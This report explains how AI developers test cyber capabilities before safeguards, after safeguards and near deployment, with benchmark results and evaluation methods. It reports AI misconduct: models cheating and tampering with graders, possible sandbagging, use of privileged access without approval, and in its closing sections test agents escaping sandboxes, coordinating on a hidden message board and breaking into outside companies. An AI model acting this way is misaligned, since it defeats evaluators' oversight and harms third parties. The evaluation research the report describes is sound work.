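# When AI Developers Test Cyber Capabilities: Before Safeguards, After Safeguards and Near Deployment

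## What cyber evaluations measure and where they fall in a model's development

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can carry out offensive security work, such as finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, or moving from machine to machine inside a network. Developers run these tests because the skills that help defenders find and fix weaknesses can also help attackers exploit them. The results help developers decide what protections a model needs and whether to release it.

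Developers often test a model's cyber capabilities before applying any safety measures, again after adding safeguards, and again as close to deployment as possible, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the paper in February 2026. Developers test more than once because they keep changing the model as they build it.

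### From training data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers first collect text from across the internet, then clean and filter it, with some filters removing dangerous knowledge. During pretraining, the model then learns to predict this text piece by piece, and so picks up language, facts and programming. Pretraining often needs more data and computing power than any other stage, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

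Post-training covers everything the developer teaches the model afterwards. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to make its models reason at length before they answer. Ability can rise quickly during post-training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than older methods needed. Throughout, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) at one moment. Because the model changes between checkpoints, a test result applies only to the version tested.

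Safety training, usually part of post-training, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to break into someone else's server. These refusals are a model-level safeguard because they are encoded in the model's weights. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include classifiers that check requests and answers, account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both kinds for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Trained refusals come first, followed by classifiers and then offline detection that helps staff find and disrupt abuse. A developer can temporarily switch off a classifier for testing, but to test without trained refusals, it has to train a different version of the model or find a way around them.

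Employees often use a model before the public does. After an initial period of restricted use, OpenAI made Astra available to its own staff as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that reports the model's tests, says that this internal experience shaped the safeguards for the public version. Developers also keep monitoring and updating a model after release, so the stages of development overlap and repeat.

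### The main kinds of cyber test

A capture-the-flag exercise (CTF) is a security puzzle in which the solver must break something to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Human teams have long competed at CTFs. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) lists cryptography, reverse engineering and memory corruption among the usual categories. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 CTF-style challenges. The model receives a program's source code and an isolated copy to attack, and it succeeds if it recovers the flag. Much of the appeal of CTFs is that they are easy to grade. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that the model is told exactly what to look for, which would not happen with a real target, and that its training data may already contain solutions to public challenges.

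Each puzzle also tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion chains dozens of steps together. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built to test the whole chain. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, used a range called "The Last Ones" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The range simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May the model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second range that simulates an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

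Counting completed steps also measures partial progress on a range. The AI Security Institute found that, with the same limit on how much text a model could read and write, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These ranges have no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute treated its April result as evidence about small, weakly defended networks and declined to say how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

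A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers score in the same way for every model. Some consist of multiple-choice questions about security, and others, such as ExploitBench, consist of practical tasks. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and a grader checks how far the model gets toward a working exploit. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they become less useful as models approach the top score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead exploited a different one that it recalled from 2024.

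Expert-led assessments rely on security professionals instead of a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, along with ordinary research tools, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the work, because the aim was to test what the model could do alone. In other assessments, called red-teaming, experts probe the model with their own requests. Developers also run controlled trials in which people attempt security tasks with and without a model's help.

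All of these can measure ability, whereas a safeguard evaluation measures how reliably a model, or the system around it, withholds harmful help. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal counts as a success here, but in a capability test it would look like a failure to solve the task and make the model seem weaker than it is. The term "safeguard evaluation" describes the test's purpose, and the format can vary. A tester can replay a fixed list of jailbreaks or use an attacker that adapts to each answer.

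### Capability thresholds

To decide how to act on evaluation scores, developers define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which they require stronger safeguards. A company could instead base its thresholds on the amount of computing power used in training, which is simple to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on an estimate of the risk itself, which is more directly relevant but very hard to calculate. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. According to Gekker and colleagues, evaluators should be able to measure the ability fairly easily, there should be a good reason to think that it makes a particular threat more likely, and experts looking at the results should agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

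OpenAI defines two levels of cybersecurity capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about) at all levels of severity in many hardened critical systems in the real world. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. The company defines severe harm as thousands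 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The two levels also require safeguards at different times. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, and protections against the model's own misbehavior before it uses the model widely in-house. At Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The 2025 framework also calls for OpenAI to halt development at this level until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. A company with such a rule has to test capabilities during development, because it could break the rule without knowing it if it waited until just before release.

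OpenAI sets "indicative" scores on its automated tests, but no single score determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for deeper study before it makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Words such as "many" and "hardened" in the threshold definitions leave much to judgment, which makes agreement among experts harder than Gekker and colleagues would like. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It confirmed the rating on September 1, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level. The definitions may change because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules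 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August.

Other companies set different thresholds. Amazon's covers a model that could help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's covers the automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice. Thresholds across the industry often involve help for people with little expertise or attacks that need no human, but their wording differs enough that the same test results could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

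### The three stages

The Frontier Model Forum presents the three stages as common practice, not as a standard, and gives a reason for each. Developers test before adding any safeguards to measure the model's maximum cyber capability, which refusals and filters would hide. They test after adding safeguards to learn how much they reduce the harmful capability. They test again close to deployment because post-training may have made the model more capable, and the assessment should describe the final model.

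| Stage | What the developer tests | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safeguards | A version that does not refuse, with good tools and no classifiers | What is the most this model can do? | Has it reached a capability threshold, and which safeguards does it need? |
| After safeguards | The model with its refusals and system-level safeguards working | How much harmful help still gets through? | Are the safeguards good enough, or do they need more work? |
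| Near deployment | The release candidate: the checkpoint and safeguards that the developer intends to release | Do the earlier findings hold for this version? | Release it, or test and repair further? |

The first two stages, before and after safeguards, describe a model's configuration at least as much as a moment in its development. An earlier brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, placed maximum-capability tests after the model has learned to follow instructions and before it has guardrails. That works if safety training comes last, but increasingly it does not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research in which careful selection of pretraining data built safeguards into a model from the start, and OpenAI's work on Astra's behavior began with the pretraining data. Such a model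 may never be both fully capable and wholly without safety measures.

Developers get around this by making a version of the model for testing. OpenAI's framework calls for capability tests on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may have to be a separate variant. Such a helpful-only model can come from a late checkpoint, so a "before safeguards" test may take place after the safeguards exist. In a biology example from the Astra system card, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, examined an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two safeguarded configurations in one assessment. The same method could be used to test cyber capabilities.

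The cyber tests also ran close together. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it was still measuring the model's abilities and had already stepped up testing of its safeguards. It released Astra on September 3. On a schedule like that, testing from all three stages can fall within the same few weeks.

Some tests use a configuration between the bare model and the fully protected one. For the jailbreak tests in its system card, OpenAI left Astra's trained refusals in place but turned off the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, so the results cover only one layer of protection. Some of the exploit results in *Path to Astra* come from tests using the access that OpenAI gives defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue, and an ordinary user's version may not match them. Anyone comparing two cyber scores needs to know which safeguards were on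 during each test and which checkpoint the testers used.

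## Testing without safeguards to find maximum capability

Safeguards can fail if an attacker finds a jailbreak, or steals a model's weights and trains away its refusals. Developers therefore test what a model can do without safeguards. The tester picks a version of the model that does not refuse, turns off the classifiers around it, connects it to security tools, and decides how much time and how many attempts it gets. The tester then grades the attempts and compares the result with a capability threshold. Each of these choices can change the score, sometimes by as much as a new model generation does.

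### Removing the refusals

A refusal counts as a failure in a capability test, and on a long task a single refusal can end the attack. Suppose a model could carry out every step of a 32-step intrusion but refused 3% of the time at each step. It would get through all 32 steps without refusing in only about 38% of runs (0.97³²). A tester who saw only the final results would conclude that the model usually lacks the skill to finish.

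A helpful-only model avoids this, and developers sometimes share one with outside evaluators. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, received both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version for its pre-release evaluation. With both versions, an evaluator can check whether a model scored low because it lacked the skill or because it refused. Developers can also switch off the classifiers for evaluators, as in SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra.

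Published cyber results do not always come from a model with its safeguards removed this fully. OpenAI gives helpful-only scores for some of Astra's biology tests but mentions no helpful-only model in its cyber results. The exploit scores it published before the release reflect the access it gives vetted defenders, so any remaining refusals would have lowered them. The AI Security Institute does not state in its April post on Claude Mythos Preview which safeguards were on, so refusals may have kept the model from completing some steps.

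### Correcting a score for refusals

A tester who has only the ordinary model can adjust its score afterwards. Suppose the model faces 100 tasks, solves 42, fails 28 and refuses 30. Its raw score is 42%. One correction drops the refused tasks and divides the solved tasks by those that remain:

42 / (100 − 30) = 60%

SecureBio corrected Astra's scores this way. OpenAI instead counts each refusal as a success, which in this example gives (42 + 30) / 100 = 72%, and treats the result as a cautious upper limit on how well the model would have done on that test.

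The 60% figure assumes that the model would have solved the refused tasks as often as the others, and there is usually little reason to believe that. A model tends to refuse the requests that look most dangerous. If those are also the hardest, it might have solved only 3 of the 30, for a true score of 45%. But if it refused simple requests that are blatantly harmful, such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes, it could have solved all 30, for a true score of 72%. The corrected score also becomes less reliable as refusals rise, because it is based on fewer tasks. If a model refused 90 tasks and solved 8 of the other 10, its corrected score of 80% would be based on only ten tasks.

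In one of Astra's biology tests, the correction changes the conclusion. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3% (38 questions) before the correction and 90% (54 questions) after it, moving from below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% to above it. The whole difference came from 16 questions that Astra refused or did not fully answer. Dropping those questions would have given 38 out of 44, or 86%.

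Counting refusals as successes can also distort comparisons between models, because a model that refuses more earns more credit. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests. OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training rather than new ability.

Neither correction works well on a cyber range. If a model refuses at step 5 of 32, evaluators can't tell how it would have handled the remaining 27 steps and have no sensible way to score them. Using a helpful-only model therefore matters most for this kind of test.

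### Tools, tokens and attempts

A model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs agent software, often called a harness, which lets it run commands, read the results, keep notes and recover from mistakes. Designing the harness is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its full ability.

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished the attack. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk" and that the unit to assess is the model together with its harness, its tools and the freedom it has to act. Booz Allen sells cyber services and gains from such a warning, but the results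 from its own harness also undercut its own ranking.

Testers also set a token budget. Tokens are short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a long attack can use tens of millions of them. On The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate range, the AI Security Institute let the leading models use up to 100 million tokens per run and plotted the average number of steps completed against the tokens used. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when its budget ran out, and the institute expects it would have completed more steps with more tokens.

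Results on the same range also show how much a score can depend on the token budget. When the institute compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-4o under the same token limit, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps. GPT-4o's runs went no further than 10 million tokens, so Opus 4.6's increase from about 10 steps to 16 came with at least ten times as many tokens. That gain was about as large as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. A score is hard to interpret without its budget, and if the curve is still rising at the limit, the tester has not found the maximum. A flat curve would be better evidence of the maximum, although a better harness might make it rise again.

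Even a clear failure may have little to do with the skill a range is supposed to test. In April, Mythos could not complete Cooling Tower, the institute's industrial-control range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

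A model's measured capability also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts and a 97% chance in ten. Some tests report the average result and others the best of several attempts, and the two can differ widely. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives both figures for CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

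The best of several attempts is usually a better measure of maximum capability than the average, because an attacker can also try again. This holds when an attacker looks for flaws in a copy of software on their own computer, where a failed attempt wastes only time and money. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the average is more informative.

### Deciding what counts as success

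A model can also pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one software task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs that involved cheating.

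Those were software tasks. Cheating is harder to define in a cyber test, because breaking into the test environment itself shows hacking skill. Benchmarks differ in how they handle this. ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel, gives credit only if the model runs its own code on the target and retrieves a flag generated for that run. An AI judge must also confirm that the model used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran a version that stays offline throughout, which makes cheating harder and gives the model fewer ways to break out of the test.

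ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run code of the model's choosing. A model that makes the target run its chosen code in any of five attempts receives full credit for the flaw. Otherwise, its score is the share of the 16 signs it showed across all five attempts. This method captures progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss, but it also gave Astra credit for exploiting a flaw other than the one in the task.

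Sometimes the grader is faulty. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in two browser engines. OpenAI found that the public grading program could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, so it added an AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant source files stops the attack.

### Astra's benchmark scores and the problem of memory

When a benchmark uses old, published flaws, a model may reproduce a memorized solution instead of working one out. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI suspected that it affected Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which Astra reached even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

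To reduce this problem, OpenAI built an internal version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended, so Astra could not have read about them. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that OpenAI's figures for this version were 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attacks.

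Contamination may not explain the whole fall from 100% to 39%. The newer flaws may be harder, and the scores may use different scales, since OpenAI describes the internal results as rates of running code on the target, whereas the ExploitBench score pools five attempts. The comparison with Sol is more useful. If Astra were ahead mainly because it remembered more, its lead should shrink on flaws that neither model had seen, but it grew from about 1.3 times Sol's score to 3.4 times. This suggests a real gain in skill, although the set has only 20 flaws and will no longer test models on unseen flaws once later models train on text about them.

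| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | Exploit 20 recent V8 flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws, with no partial credit | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function, without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
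| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software components similar to those in OpenAI's own systems | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware in 226 challenges | 38% | 15% |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete ten long attack scenarios (average success rate) | 59% | 27% |

The ExploitGym figures also come from Penligent, and the rest of the table from OpenAI and Irregular. Two of the tests limit the role of memory in other ways. SRE-Bench uses 19 programs that its makers wrote privately, so their code should not appear in any training data. Astra still came close to the top score, which shows that a private test can become too easy as quickly as a public one. In Sandbox Bench, all but one of the flaws were previously unknown, so the models had almost nothing to remember. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and Sol broke one. Astra did best against runtimes, the software that runs other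 programs, breaking four of five, compared with five of fourteen file parsers and one of three network proxies.

### Attacks on real, hardened software

Even in a fresh benchmark, the model receives a prepared target or directions on where to look. OpenAI's expert-led tests on a browser and an operating-system kernel came closer to what the Critical threshold describes. In these tests, Astra ran in the standard version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with web access, the "Ultra" reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents.

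After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, the version people use. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, the finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine when the browser opened a file.

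The second stage of that test matters more than the first. Had OpenAI stopped at 29 hours, a skeptic could have attributed the success to the missing protections. The extra work took Astra less than half as long as the original attack, which gives a rough idea of how much the protections slowed it down.

Within 12 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and built an attack that gave an ordinary user administrator privileges. This type of attack requires existing access to the machine, so it would not by itself let in a stranger from the internet. An attacker could combine it with another flaw that provides that access.

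Irregular tested a much wider range of targets. Its FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Each has a goal that a grader can verify, but no planted flaw or prepared route. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra's discoveries included a flaw in a widely used open-source database that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it also found a way for an app that had permission to read text messages to change or delete them.

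Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Oddly, both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Human experts' predictions may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model, so it is risky to infer from the labels what the next model will be able to do.

Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result, in which experts saw Astra escape the sandbox around web content. Irregular also recorded an attack on a common browser, but Irregular had disabled that sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it.

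Elicitation may explain part of the difference. OpenAI let Astra use the web and dozens of subordinate agents and gave it 41 hours in all, while Irregular's test environments had no public internet access. The two organizations may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's result is stronger evidence of what Astra can do at its best, while Irregular's better shows how often it succeeds across many targets. The threshold requires that Astra be able to break "many" critical systems, and two successes in OpenAI's laboratory are weak evidence of that by themselves. The unknown flaws that Astra exploited in Irregular's tests and in Sandbox Bench broaden the evidence somewhat, though they were mostly in less protected software.

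### Zero Energy

OpenAI's other condition for the Critical level is a new kind of attack carried out from start to finish. To test for this, evaluators have to leave the model to find its own way in. The Last Ones was unsuitable because its designers had built in a vulnerable route. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, with results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no such route. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled.

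Zero Energy simulates the internal network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figures of 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run.

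The institute had expected the range to remain a useful test for longer. Success rates on it no longer distinguish the two Astra models, so time and cost are now the useful measures. Both fell by more than 60% from one model to the next, which matters to an attacker who wants to try many targets.

The models got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, in particular the condition about new attacks on hardened targets.

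Because of a setup error, the models started with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but they were in effect intruders who already had a foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can move through a protected network, but weaker evidence that they can enter one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

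Zero Energy also had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network offers fewer ways in but is easier to search.

The biggest gap may be the lack of active defenders in the range. In Irregular's short tests of how well models avoid detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, even though Astra was far ahead on longer attacks. Astra apparently improved more at breaking into systems than at staying hidden, so its lead could be much smaller on a range with active defenders.

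### Why the score is not an upper bound

These tests aim to find the most a model can do, but evaluators say their results may understate it. The AI Security Institute describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and notes that different prompts, further fine-tuning, longer runs or another harness could bring out more capability.

Removing refusals does not guarantee a better score. OpenAI ran several of Astra's biology tests on both the standard model and a helpful-only one. On a test of predicting how mutations affect the human protein SHP2, the helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the standard model 0.40, where higher is better. The helpful-only model did slightly better on two other tests, about how coronaviruses enter cells and how viruses that infect bacteria evolve.

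OpenAI does not explain the SHP2 result. Training a model to stop refusing may weaken its other skills, or the difference may be due to chance. In either case, a developer that tested only the helpful-only model would have reported a score that was too low. OpenAI tested both models and reported the higher score, which is a sensible precaution for cyber tests too.

A model might also deliberately underperform, and OpenAI concedes that it would probably not catch Astra reliably if it did so covertly.

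A successful run proves that the model can do that task in that environment, and better elicitation can only raise the estimate. But it does not set a floor for what the model can do in the real world. Memory of old flaws, a disabled sandbox, a misconfigured starting point or a network without defenders can each make a model look more dangerous than it would be against a live target. A score can therefore overstate what an attacker would achieve with the model even if it understates what the model could do in the test.

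A few convincing successes can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, even if the tester used a mediocre harness and a small budget. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model remains below it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, failed every run on the Zero Energy range, but in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

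## Testing during development and the risks of the tests themselves

If a developer waits until a model is finished to measure its maximum capability, it will already have stored many copies of the model's weights and may already be using the model internally. Harm can occur during that period. The tests can also cause harm, because they direct a model with few safeguards to break into computers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation.

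### Why some tests can't wait for release

People with little money or skill usually can't do much harm with a model until the developer releases it widely. Developers can therefore wait until closer to release to address that risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

Other dangers don't depend on release. A sophisticated attacker could steal the weights during training and run the model without classifiers. To decide how heavily to guard the weights, a developer has to know roughly what the model can do. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them.

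Employees also use unreleased models, often as coding agents with access to the company's code and machines. Before giving Astra to its staff, OpenAI required it to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within what people intend and allow. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehavior, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. A model with strong cyber skills could do more damage by overstepping this way.

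An agent can also cause harm during training or testing, even if no one misuses or steals it. The Forum adds that a model capable of deception could undermine the assessments. So the argument for late testing holds for misuse by low-resource actors, but a rule that required tests only before public release would miss these other risks. It would also exempt any model that the company never planned to release.

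### Early-warning tests

A thorough assessment of a model near a capability threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if it finds something worrying. Developers can't do that for every checkpoint. Some instead run quick automated tests, which the Forum calls leading indicators, during training. These include benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers look for results that break from the pattern of earlier models.

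Developers also choose which training runs to watch, based on how much computing power a run will use, whether it includes a major improvement in method, and whether the model is meant to be the company's flagship. When the Forum described the practice in April 2025, a few companies had begun building dashboards to follow the indicators in real time, but this was not yet standard.

If scores jump, the developer should investigate immediately and run more thorough tests. If those confirm the jump, the developer may tighten security for the rest of training, reduce the number of people with access and add guardrails before staff use the model. The developer should also look into an unexpectedly low score, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

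Early checkpoints are poor predictors of final ability. Before fine-tuning, a model may not follow instructions well enough for a benchmark to be informative. In long attacks, small gains at each step also compound, so a tester who counts only finished attacks can see almost no success at one checkpoint and a large jump at a later one. Suppose a checkpoint completes each step of a 32-step attack 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt. It will finish about 3% of its attempts (0.90³²). If later training raises its success rate at each step to 98%, it will finish about 52%.

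Partial credit gives more warning. In the same example, the average number of steps completed rises from about 9 to 23, so substantial progress is already visible at the early checkpoint. But even a good indicator measures performance on a test, and the Forum says developers can't yet reliably predict how a benchmark gain will translate into real-world capability. Developers have reason to act on a high early score, but should mostly take a low one as a sign to test again later.

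### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws, to estimate their maximum cyber capabilities. The model mainly responsible for what followed was a research prototype, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had reduced the models' cyber refusals and turned off the classifiers it uses in production. It had also not extended two other protections to these tests: monitoring of the models' chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), and the standing instructions and agent software that customers' versions run with. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out through an internal service for installing software.

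The trouble had started during training in May, when agents that OpenAI had set to work separately began leaving messages for one another on that service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Late that month, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. The cyber evaluations then resumed. By July 8, the agents had set up a new board, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face.

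Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Agents continued moving through OpenAI's research systems until July 19, when a security alert prompted the company to investigate. A day later, it connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six-day inquiry on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 joined the attack. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

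OpenAI had first explained the attack as a search for the test's answers, but the researchers found that the agents most often said they joined it to learn how the grader worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Within four hours the agents had worked out a general way to cheat at ExploitGym, but many reasoned that the grader would reject an answer obtained that way. Tricking or tampering with the grader could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

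Most of the trouble arose on the hardest tasks. OpenAI counted 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks that its models had never solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training may also have encouraged the behavior. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had then reinforced them. Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and declined to take part.

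OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found the production instructions and agent software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. METR and Redwood did not check these claims, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the company's response.

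The incident is strong evidence against testing only before public release, since a rule requiring only those tests would not have covered the prototype. But testing early was not enough either. OpenAI was measuring this model's capabilities during development, and the test itself gave the model its opportunity to do harm.

### Incidents at other organizations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts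 and found no others as serious.

In all four cases Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The classifiers were off, though in the three incidents disclosed in July the models still had their safety training. In one case Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

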